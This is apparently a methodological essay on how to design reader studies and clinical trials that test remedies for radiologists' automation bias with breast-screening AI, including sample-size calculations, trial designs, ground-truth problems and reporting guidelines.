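A remedy that reduces the harm from wrong advice may also reduce the benefit of right advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, randomly assigned 400 people to ordinary advice from a language model or to one of three remedies: a disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was unsure about, or advice that hinted at the answer without stating it. Half of the advice on logic questions from the American law school admission test was wrong. Highlighting and hints made people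 significantly better at resisting wrong advice, but seemed to make them follow right advice less often. The disclaimer helped people do both on the logic questions, but not when they estimated the number of beans in a jar. None of the remedies significantly changed overall performance on either task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, reports that several remedies had a negative or at best neutral effect on appropriate reliance.

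*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes measuring two losses separately, one from following an AI too often or too rarely and the other from failing to tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

In breast screening, researchers should do the calculation twice, because a single score would treat a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall as equally bad. For women with cancer, e is the share of cancers the AI misses, and the net effect is a change in sensitivity. For healthy women, e is the share the AI wrongly flags, and the net effect is a change in specificity.

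### Building a better study

A reader study could test the practice sessions that looked promising in the Berlin simulator experiments. Researchers would randomly assign radiologists to practise with an AI that sometimes fails or to attend a sham session, balancing the two arms by experience. The sham should take as long and have the same teacher, so that attention and effort are equal, but it should cover something unlikely to affect reliance, such as the software's menus. A session that showed only the AI's successes would be a poor sham because it might make radiologists trust the AI more, which would make the real session look better by comparison. A study of heatmaps would need a group with no overlay as well as a group with a sham heatmap, because a coloured patch in a random place could mislead readers and make the real heatmap look better.

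After the session, each radiologist could read 72 mammograms with the AI: 12 cancers it missed, 12 false alarms and 48 on which it was right. She would also read a different set of 72 without the AI, and other radiologists would swap the two sets. Every image would then have both aided and unaided readings, but nobody would see the same image twice. At 25 seconds per mammogram, each radiologist would need about an hour to read all 144. The unaided readings would also show whether the practice session had simply made people better at reading mammograms.

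A hospital that uses two readers might also want the study to include wrong opinions from a colleague for comparison, because people may defer to any first opinion, whether or not it comes from a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a human, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

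The study should use errors the AI actually made. Researchers can run a commercial product on old examinations with known outcomes and collect the cancers it missed and the healthy women it flagged. Any heatmap or score would then come from the same calculation as the error, which may not have been true when the Milan researchers shifted the AI's categories. This takes a large archive, because if the AI misses one cancer per 1,000 mammograms, finding 96 missed cancers would take about 96,000 mammograms. Researchers should also choose the cases without looking at how well the study's own readers had done on them, because some good readings are luck.

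The researchers should publicly register one primary outcome before the study begins. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, wrong advice significantly reduced residents' accuracy in choosing the patient's next step, but the fall in BI-RADS accuracy was not statistically significant. A researcher who chose between those outcomes after seeing the data could report either that wrong advice did harm or that it made no clear difference. The share of AI-missed cancers that the radiologists also miss would be a good primary outcome for the practice session, with false alarms and gain as secondary outcomes.

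The radiologists should return about three months later to read new images, because a remedy that works only for an afternoon is of little use. Some will not come back. In a 2026 crossover study of X-ray annotation, 17 of the 68 people enrolled missed the second session, only four weeks after the first. At that dropout rate, the study would need to start with 64 radiologists per arm to have 48 per arm at the retest.

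### How many readers?

*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* recommends planning a study around the smallest effect that would matter clinically, with power (the chance of detecting that effect if it is real) of at least 80%. Suppose that radiologists follow wrong advice in 36% of readings, as they did in AI-first reading in Milan, and that a reduction to 25% would be worthwhile. With 80% power and two-sided significance at 5%, the number of wrong-advice readings in each arm is

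(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.36 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.36 − 0.25)² ≈ 271.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. If the researchers planned instead for the fall to about 18% reported in Milan, they would need only 92 readings, but they could easily miss a smaller, worthwhile benefit.

The figure of 271 holds only if every reading is independent. A radiologist who accepts one wrong suggestion is probably more likely than average to accept the next, so her 12 readings provide less information than readings by 12 different people would. The usual correction is to multiply the number of readings by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of wrong-advice cases per reader and ρ is the correlation between one reader's results. With 12 cases and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 11 × 0.1 = 2.1. Each arm then needs 271 × 2.1 ≈ 569 readings,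 or 48 radiologists.

| Wrong-advice cases per reader | Readers per arm, ρ = 0.05 | Readers per arm, ρ = 0.1 | Readers per arm, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 57 | 68 | 91 |
| 12 | 36 | 48 | 73 |
| 24 | 25 | 38 | 64 |

When the correlation is 0.1, doubling the number of cases per reader from 12 to 24 reduces the number of radiologists needed in each arm by only ten. An arm would still need at least 28 radiologists, however many cases each one reads. The correlation is a guess. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis of lung nodule studies, reports that none of the included studies gave the correlations within readers. Researchers could help later studies by publishing this number.

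The choice of cases can raise the requirement further, because readings of the same case are also correlated. If both arms read the same cases, a hard-to-see cancer adds errors to both, and these cancel out in the comparison. But differences in the remedy's effect from case to case don't cancel, as Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) explain in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. For example, a practice session might help radiologists find small masses but not distorted tissue, so its measured benefit would depend on which cancers the researchers picked.

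Suppose this effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across cases. If everyone reads the same 12 cases, the cases contribute a standard error of 15/√12 = 4.3 points, and the readers contribute 3.9 points. The combined standard error is 5.8 points, which lowers the power from 80% to about 47%. Even an unlimited number of radiologists would raise the power to only about 72%. The researchers could treat the 12 cases as fixed and ignore this uncertainty, but then their result would apply only to those 12 cases.

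A larger pool of cases would restore statistical power without adding work for each reader. The researchers could divide 96 missed cancers into eight sets of 12 and give each set to some radiologists in both arms. With 56 radiologists per arm, this would bring power back to 80%. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, each participant judged 16 listings from a pool of 64, and the listings differed greatly in difficulty while the participants hardly differed in ability. Radiologists probably vary more in ability than those participants did, but the experiment shows that differences between cases can affect results more than differences between readers.

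Trials need far fewer radiologists when the remedy can be switched on and off, like a heatmap. Each radiologist can read with and without the heatmap, in random order, so differences in skill between readers cancel out. This design doesn't work for practice sessions, because radiologists can't unlearn them. On the same assumptions, and if heatmaps help every reader and case equally, a heatmap trial would need about 21 radiologists instead of 96.

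Even a study with 48 radiologists per arm could not prove a net benefit where the AI is seldom wrong. If the AI errs on 5% of images, reducing harm by 11 points adds 0.05 × 11 = 0.55 points to overall accuracy, and losing 0.6 points of gain on the other 95% would cancel that. If each radiologist also reads 48 images with correct advice and gets about 90% of them right, with the same correlation of 0.1 between readings, the 95% confidence interval for the change in gain would extend about 4 points either side of the estimate. Narrowing it to 0.6 points would take around 50 times as many radiologists. The study could show that practice reduces harm and rule out a large loss of gain, but a small loss could still outweigh the benefit.

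### Testing two remedies together

Researchers can use a 2×2 factorial design to test two remedies with the same readers. To test practice sessions and heatmaps, they would randomly assign 96 radiologists to four groups of 24: neither remedy, practice only, heatmaps only, or both. They would estimate the effect of practice by comparing the 48 who practised with the 48 who did not, and the effect of heatmaps by comparing the 48 who saw them with the 48 who did not. Two separate studies with 48 radiologists per group would need 192 in total.

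This works well only if each remedy has about the same effect with and without the other. The table shows two possibilities for how often radiologists follow wrong advice.

| | Effects add up | Remedies catch the same errors |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36% | 36% |
| Practice only | 25% | 25% |
| Heatmaps only | 25% | 25% |
| Both | 14% | 25% |
| Average effect of practice | 11 points | 5.5 points |

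If practice and heatmaps help radiologists catch the same errors, practice adds nothing for those who already have heatmaps. Its average effect would then be half as large, and the study's power to detect it would fall from 80% to about 29%. Researchers could compare the group with practice alone against the group with neither remedy, but each group has only 24 radiologists. To detect an interaction of 11 points between the remedies with 80% power, the study would need 384 radiologists, four times as many as it has.

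*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* used such a design, with 60 people in each of four groups. The researchers calculated that they could detect an average effect of 3.7 points, but that an effect within one half of the design would have to reach 5.9 points to be detected. The 3.7-point figure seems to assume a one-sided test, and with a two-sided test it would be about 4.2. The researchers could not tell whether the two additions to the display interacted. Explanations might have made the separate advice somewhat less useful or much more useful.

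A factorial study is a good choice for remedies that work in different ways. For example, practice might mostly help radiologists catch cancers the AI leaves unmarked, while heatmaps might mostly help them recognize its false alarms. The effects of two reminders to be careful are more likely to overlap.

### What happens when half the women have cancer

The proposed set of 72 mammograms includes 24 cancers, the 12 that the AI missed and 12 that it flagged, so a third of the women have cancer. If only 10% had cancer, the set would need 240 mammograms. At the screening rate of about 6 in 1,000, it would need 4,000, which would take 28 hours to read. Researchers therefore use test sets enriched with extra cancers, but a reader who keeps finding cancer may start to read differently.

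Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied this with 758 old screening mammograms from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Half came from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Two of three breast radiologists read each mammogram separately. If either flagged a woman, two of the three discussed her case and decided whether to recall her. They did this first without AI and six weeks later with it.

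| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study readers without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study readers with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

Without AI, the study readers recalled 124 of the 379 healthy women, while the original readers had recalled 6. No screening programme could recall a third of its healthy participants. Nobody had told the study readers how common cancer was in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed and became more willing to recall women.

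The AI's threshold was set for ordinary screening, and its output led the readers to behave more as they would in ordinary screening. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish this kind of automation bias, in which missed cancers and false alarms change in opposite directions, from a general increase in mistakes. Changing the AI's threshold might correct a shift towards fewer recalls, but a general increase in mistakes would need a different remedy.

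The readers in the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues showed the same pattern, and two thirds of the women in that set had cancer. The enriched set may have made the readers more willing to recall women when reading alone than they would be in a clinic, which would give the AI more room to lower their sensitivity. But readers who expect a lot of cancer might also be quicker to overrule an AI that has marked nothing, so enrichment could make automation bias look either larger or smaller.

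The Karolinska comparison does not isolate the effect of prevalence. The original readers were different people who, unlike the study readers, knew about earlier biopsies and any symptoms the women had reported. The session with AI always came second, and two of the three study readers co-wrote the paper.

Giving both arms the same mix of images keeps the comparison fair, but the size of the effect might not carry over to ordinary screening. Researchers could check by randomly assigning some radiologists in each arm to read the set with 10% cancer, which would take 100 minutes. If practice reduced missed cancers by similar amounts in both sets, the result would be more likely to hold at lower cancer rates.

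### Deciding the right answer without AI

Researchers need to know the right answer before they can judge whether advice was wrong. For cancer, they can usually get it from pathology and follow-up, but for many other findings, experts must decide from the images. *G4 & the balanced metric family* describes a common solution, in which independent experts who take no part in the readings set the reference standard.

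*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much can depend on who sets the ground truth. The researchers asked 51 Hungarian secondary-school students to judge whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, once with an AI and once without, in random order. The X-rays came from a labelled public collection, and the researchers had trained the AI on other labelled images from it. A panel of one radiologist and two residents then graded the 50 X-rays again, without seeing the old labels or the AI's answers, and found 23 too uncertain to call either way.

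| | Collection's labels (50 images) | Panel's labels (27 clear images) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% (p = 0.002) | 80.8% (p = 0.18) |
| Wrong answers changed to right after seeing the AI | 184 | 61 |
| Right answers changed to wrong after seeing the AI | 59 | 40 |
| Decisions that followed wrong advice | 15.6% | 7.8% |

Both columns use the same student decisions, but the AI's benefit appears clear in one and doubtful in the other. Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 uncertain images, where the AI steered students towards the collection's label.

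The new labels explain only part of the difference. On the 27 clear images, the old labels also gave a small, non-significant benefit, so leaving out the uncertain images mattered more than relabelling the others. However, the benefit was also non-significant when Baltay and colleagues kept all 50 images and counted the uncertain ones as all diseased or all healthy. The rate of decisions that followed wrong advice fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when they dropped the uncertain images, and to 7.8% when they switched to the panel's labels. The panel's labels were not necessarily better, since its members often disagreed before they discussed the images.

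No AI had made the collection's labels, and Baltay and colleagues found no sign that the AI and the labels shared a tendency to miss disease. Experts who see the AI's output while setting the reference could introduce such a tendency, because they are also open to automation bias. Suppose an AI misses 20 cancers and readers miss 12 of them, or 60%. If the experts follow the AI and label 5 of the 20 as healthy, including 4 that the readers missed, the study will record 8 misses among 15 cancers, or 53%. It will also count the readers' correct finding of the fifth cancer as a false alarm.

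Pathology does not fully prevent this. If a hospital already uses the AI, radiologists are less likely to biopsy a woman whose mammogram it left unmarked, and her cancer may not be found before the study closes. Researchers can avoid the problem by using mammograms from before the hospital introduced AI, with enough follow-up for missed cancers to appear. The Karolinska researchers could do this because their mammograms dated from 2010 to 2013 and a regional registry had recorded the later diagnoses.

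## Testing remedies in clinical practice

A reader study can show that a remedy works on a test set, but radiologists may behave differently at work. In about half an hour of reading, each radiologist in the study of practice sessions outlined above would encounter 12 cancers that the AI had missed. In screening, she might need four years to encounter that many. In the study, she would also know that researchers were checking her answers.

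Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, measured how much the setting can affect radiologists’ readings. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at a large teaching hospital. Each mammogram went to one radiologist. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 in a laboratory session of about three hours.

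The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers at work and 12% in the laboratory. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six laboratory readers. Evans and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the rarity of cancer at work, where it appeared in about 1% of the mammograms, compared with 50% in the laboratory. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 50 readings at work involved cancers. If all the readings were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference would be about 5 to 31 points.

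A remedy could do more good in the clinic than in the laboratory because there are more misses to prevent, or it could do less good if radiologists stop applying what they learned. The history of computer-aided detection is a reason for caution. The National Cancer Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Intervention for Improving Interpretation of Screening Mammography* reports that those tools, developed to help radiologists, were associated with lower diagnostic accuracy once clinics adopted them.

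### The same AI in both arms

Most clinical trials of AI compare it with no AI. To test a remedy, a trial needs the same AI with the same settings in both arms, so that only the remedy differs. Saini, Jassar and colleagues (2026), in *From scanner to scalpel*, recommend that comparative trials use a locked version of the software. An update during the trial could change which cancers the AI misses.

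If the remedy is a feature of the display, such as a heatmap, the software can switch it on or off for each examination. A large American trial already randomises the use of AI this way. According to TrialX, a website that lists clinical trials, within minutes of the imaging an automated system assigns each mammogram to be read with or without AI, so staff can't predict the assignment. The same system could randomise whether the radiologist sees a heatmap.

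The effects of training can't be switched off, so researchers have to randomise radiologists. They could assign individual radiologists to a practice session or a sham session, or run a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups such as hospitals or reading teams. The choice depends largely on how likely contamination is, where radiologists in the control arm learn the remedy from their colleagues. For example, a radiologist who has just learned that the AI misses distorted tissue will probably mention it in the reading room.

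### Counting the cancers that the AI misses

Suppose 6 in 1,000 screened women have cancer and the AI detects 90% of the cancers. It then misses 0.6 cancers per 1,000 screens. The reader-study calculation required 271 wrong-advice cases per arm to detect a fall from 36% to 25% in how often radiologists follow wrong advice. To collect that many missed cancers, each arm needs

271 ÷ 0.0006 ≈ 450,000 screens,

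or about 900,000 in total. The entire Dutch programme screened 874,391 women in 2024, according to Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*.

False alarms are much easier to collect than missed cancers. *Diagnostic capabilities of artificial intelligence as an additional reader* cites a study by Kim and others in which AI had a sensitivity of 89.7% and a specificity of 96.5%. At those rates, the AI would wrongly flag about 35 healthy women per 1,000 screened, or 58 for every cancer it missed. A trial arm would reach 271 false alarms after about 7,800 screens.

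The 36% figure may be too high for false alarms in real screening, where radiologists dismiss many of the AI's marks. If they recalled 10% of the wrongly flagged women and the remedy reduced this to 7%, each arm would need about 1,350 false alarms, which would take about 39,000 screens. This is still less than a tenth of the screens needed to test the remedy on missed cancers.

A moderate-sized trial could therefore show convincingly that a remedy prevents unnecessary recalls, but provide almost no evidence on whether it prevents missed cancers. Hospitals shouldn't assume that it does both, because in the Berlin simulator experiments, practice with one kind of failure did not protect students against the other.

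The 450,000 figure also depends heavily on the assumptions. In the English data that Gommers analysed, screening detected 9.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and another 2.2 appeared before the next round. An AI that missed 10% of this combined total would miss 1.14 cancers per 1,000 examinations, and each arm would need about 240,000 screens.

The required sample size rises if we account for cancers that leave no visible sign on the mammogram, which no remedy can help a radiologist find. Gommers cites estimates that only 17% to 58% of interval cancers are visible in hindsight. If 40% of the cancers the AI missed were invisible, and the remedy worked as previously assumed on the rest, the overall miss rate would fall from 61.6% to 55%. Detecting that smaller difference would take about 870 cancers missed by the AI per arm, or 1.5 million screens.

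### Randomising radiologists or hospitals

Clustering by radiologist raises the required sample size again. Suppose each mammogram has one reader, each radiologist reads 5,000 a year, and the trial lasts two years. Each radiologist will see about six cancers that the AI missed. If the correlation between results from the same radiologist is 0.1, the design effect is 1.5, so each arm needs 68 radiologists and about 680,000 screens.

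Now suppose the researchers randomise hospitals with ten radiologists each. Colleagues at one hospital share equipment, patients and habits, so their results will be correlated too, though less strongly. If that correlation is 0.02, the design effect for the 60 missed cancers at each hospital is

1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 + (60 − 6) × 0.02 = 2.58.

Each arm then needs about 700 missed cancers, which means 12 hospitals, 120 radiologists and 1.2 million screens.

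Randomising radiologists instead of hospitals can make a trial much smaller, but contamination between the arms can cancel this advantage. If a quarter of the remedy's effect reaches the control arm, the difference between the arms shrinks to three quarters of its size. The number of cases needed then grows by a factor of 1/0.75², or about 1.8, which raises the number of radiologists from 68 to about 121. With more contamination than that, randomising hospitals is more efficient under these assumptions.

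Double reading also makes it harder to randomise individual radiologists, because the two who read one woman's mammograms could be in different arms. The researchers would then have to analyse the decision each radiologist made before any discussion, and could not attribute the woman's final result to either arm.

### Introducing the remedy in stages

A health service may want every hospital to have the training eventually but have too few teachers to start everywhere at once. Researchers can then run a stepped-wedge trial, in which all hospitals begin without the training and adopt it one group at a time, in random order. Each hospital contributes data from before and after its training, which reduces the influence of lasting differences between hospitals.

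The weakness of the design is that most of the months after training fall late in the trial. If radiologists everywhere gradually learned where the AI fails, they would miss fewer of its missed cancers each month, even if the training were useless. A simple comparison of months before and after training would then make the training look effective. The analysis has to compare, within each month, hospitals that have had the training with those still waiting for it.

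Once the last group has adopted the remedy, no hospital is left for comparison, so the trial can't show whether the benefit lasts. That is a serious drawback for practice sessions, whose effects nobody has measured beyond a few hours. It would be better to train half of the hospitals at the start and the other half two years later. All would still get the training, and the researchers would have a control group for two years.

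### Test cases in the worklist

Airports measure how well screeners find rare targets by using software to project the image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag. The software then tells the screener that it was a test. Evans and colleagues did much the same in radiology with old mammograms, giving each a fictitious name, date of birth and identification number. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file a final abnormal report, and none reported recognising one beforehand.

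In a trial of practice sessions, every radiologist in both arms could receive one old mammogram a month with a cancer that the AI had missed. The twelve extra mammograms would add about five minutes of reading a year and raise the share of mammograms with cancer from 0.6% to 0.8%. The researchers would already know the diagnoses, so they wouldn't have to wait years for missed cancers to appear. They could also see whether the benefit of the practice sessions faded from month to month. They would need to run each old mammogram through the current software, because a newer version might find the cancer.

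With 12 test cases from each radiologist, and the correlations used above, a trial would take one year instead of two. Each arm would still need about ten hospitals, down from 12, because extra cases from the same hospital add less and less information.

They could also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. A radiologist who would normally meet three AI-missed cancers a year would now meet 15. If the researchers tell her each time she catches a test case, she also learns that the AI misses cancers. The control arm would then receive a mild version of the training, and the trial would underestimate the training's benefit. The researchers could withhold feedback until the end of the trial, but a radiologist who never hears what became of a suspicious case may guess that it was a test.

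Larger numbers of test cases could also affect ordinary reading. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, asked people who were not radiologists to search images for a letter and, in a second experiment, for fuzzy discs resembling tumours. Either two people searched each image, or one person searched a set to which the researchers had added images with known targets, raising the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. People in the second condition found more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in their ability to distinguish images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial of the method. Their result suggests that test cases should stay rare in studies meant to measure how radiologists normally read.

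Chen and Howe told their participants about the added images because they thought deceiving professional radiologists in a clinic would be impossible. A trial needs little deception. All 14 radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues gave written consent to take part in a prospective study. Radiologists could agree in advance to receive occasional test cases at unannounced times, and learn the full purpose afterwards. They would also need a promise that managers won't see their individual results, because otherwise some might recall more women to protect themselves.

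To protect real patients, fictitious ones must not take up appointments or enter the programme's statistics, and their images must not delay anyone else's. Evans and colleagues report that preparing the cases and blocking them from official interpretation was challenging. Radiologists should also treat every case as real, because dismissing a real tumour as a test could harm a patient.

### Recording opinions before and after the AI

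Hospitals could also learn from ordinary cases by having radiologists record an opinion before they see the AI's output. Comparing that opinion with the final one would show when the AI changed a decision, and follow-up would show whether the change was right. Saini and colleagues also recommend monitoring how often clinicians disagree with AI advice, check it and override it.

But recording a first opinion on every case turns the procedure into AI-second reading, which is itself a proposed remedy. As a compromise, a hospital could hide the AI's output on a random 5% of examinations until the radiologist had recorded an opinion, then reveal it so that the patient still benefited from the AI. The hospital could then estimate automation bias in daily work by comparing these first opinions with decisions on the other 95%. If it read 100,000 mammograms, the hidden sample would include about 170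 false alarms by the AI, but only three cancers that the AI had missed.

Even a simple record of who flagged each woman can help show how much radiologists rely on AI. In ScreenTrustCAD, where the AI acted as a third reader for 54,991 women, the researchers found signs that radiologists relied less on the AI's flags than on a colleague's, according to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*. The researchers warn that this could reduce the number of cancers detected. A remedy that made these radiologists still more sceptical of the AI might do harm.

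### Pooling screening registries

National registries come closest to supplying enough missed cancers. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million Norwegian screen readings to see whether performance changed during a batch, allowing for differences between individual radiologists. Gommers's samples from Sweden, England and Norway contain 3.2 million examinations, and at 0.6 per 1,000, an AI would miss about 1,900 cancers among them.

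Researchers can't use existing records to test a remedy unless the records show what the AI displayed and whether the radiologist had the remedy at the time. Even with that information, hospitals that chose to train their staff would probably differ in other ways from those that didn't. Screening also differs between countries. In Gommers's samples, individual readers wrongly suspected cancer in 3.5% of cancer-free examinations in Sweden and 5.1% in Norway. England screens women every three years and Norway every two.

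It would be better to randomise hospitals within each country and then combine the results. Saini and colleagues describe federated evaluation, in which every site runs the same analysis on its own data and shares only the totals. This avoids moving patients' records across borders, but the registries would first have to agree on definitions, including how long after screening a cancer still counts as missed.

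### Outcomes that fit the remedy

Programmes already count the cancers they detect and the interval cancers that follow, but these totals can hide both automation bias in an audit and the effect of a remedy. The table shows how many screens each arm would need if a remedy reduced how often radiologists follow wrong advice from 36% to 25%, before allowing for clustering. It assumes 4.2 cancers detected at screening and 1.8 interval cancers per 1,000, and counts every additional miss as an interval cancer.

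| Outcome | Without remedy | With remedy | Screens per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's false alarms that radiologists follow | 36% | 25% | 7,800 |
| AI's missed cancers that radiologists also miss | 36% | 25% | 450,000 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.80 | 1.73 | 6.4 million |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 4.20 | 4.27 | 15 million |

A trial of practice with missed cancers should therefore use the second outcome, as in the reader study, and also count unnecessary recalls. Heatmaps seem better suited to exposing false alarms, so the natural main outcome for a heatmap trial would be unnecessary recalls, but it should also count correctly flagged cancers that radiologists dismiss. For a trial that hides low-risk labels, the main outcome would be the share of cancers found among the examinations that would have carried the label.

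Interval cancers remain useful as a safety check, and they matter more to patients than a reader's score does. A trial too small to detect a reduction in them could still rule out a large increase.

Every trial should record reading time, especially if the remedy is AI-second reading. Five extra seconds per reading would add about 2,400 hours a year in a programme the size of the Dutch one, with two readers for each woman. The software can record reading time automatically, and researchers should report the median, because one interrupted reading can last an hour.

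### What the reporting guidelines ask

Three guidelines list what researchers should report about AI in clinical studies. DECIDE-AI is for early evaluations in live care, SPIRIT-AI for trial protocols and CONSORT-AI for the results of randomised trials.

DECIDE-AI gives the most attention to the people using the software. It asks researchers to describe the users and their training, how closely they followed the intended procedure, and how often and why they departed from the AI's recommendations. It also asks about learning curves and about users who changed their minds after seeing a recommendation. A small pilot that followed DECIDE-AI would give researchers much of what they need to plan a trial of a remedy.

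Under SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, researchers should report which version of the software the trial used, what expertise users needed, how the software's output contributed to decisions, and how they identified and analysed the AI's errors. The 2022 protocol for ScreenTrustCAD includes a SPIRIT-AI section.

These are reporting standards, so a trial can satisfy all three without measuring automation bias. For example, researchers could list every error the AI made without comparing how radiologists read those cases with and without the AI's advice. A trial of a remedy should add that comparison.

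### Trials now registered

A web search on 4 December 2026 found no registered trial in clinical radiology practice that gave every arm the same AI and randomised only a remedy. The search terms covered automation bias, training against overreliance, the timing of AI output, explanations, and "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they see advice. The search used web indexes rather than the registries' own search forms, so it may have missed some trials.

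The nearest match is CREAITED, a reader study at Leicester's hospitals. *AI Timing in Chest X-ray Interpretation Using Eye-Tracking* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) lists a planned enrolment of 24 healthcare professionals. Each will read 25 chest X-rays in each of two sessions, held in random order at least four weeks apart. They will see the AI output before the X-ray in one session and after it in the other. Participants answer after seeing the first source and can revise their answer after seeing both, so the X-ray-first session also records unaided readings. But the main outcome is reading time, and if the AI were wrong on 10% of the X-rays, each participant would see wrong advice only two or three times per session.

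Several larger trials randomise access to AI. The American trial is expected to include 400,000 mammograms or patients at six sites, according to FindATrial's *Screening mammograms with or without AI assistance for breast cancer detection*. A trial in Wuhan was designed to assign 100 radiologists to write reports with or without AI and to count their errors. In a Norwegian trial of AI triage, radiologists will not know a woman's study arm when they first read her images, but they will know it at the consensus meeting. This resembles the background triage that Baltzer proposed, but the control arm has no AI triage, so the trial can't measure the effect of the blinding.

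The British EDITH trial could answer such a question with a small addition. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025) describes a plan to include 660,000 women, who take part unless they opt out, at about 30 screening centres, starting in May 2026. The trial randomises clinic days to ordinary double reading, to AI that looks for cancers after a human reader, or to AI triage in which the readers know the AI's decision. Each centre runs all three arms with one AI product. The two AI arms differ in both when the AI is used and the number of readers, and the researchers plan to compare each with double reading but not with the other AI arm.

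On half of the clinic days in the triage arm, the software could sort the mammograms as planned but hide its decision from the readers. The centres would also have to hide how many people were due to read each mammogram, since that would reveal the decision. With about 110,000 women in each half, and the English cancer rates above, an AI that missed 10% of cancers would miss about 125 in each half. Before allowing for clustering, that would be enough to detect a fall from 36% to about 20% in the share of these cancers that radiologists also missed, but not a fall to 25%.
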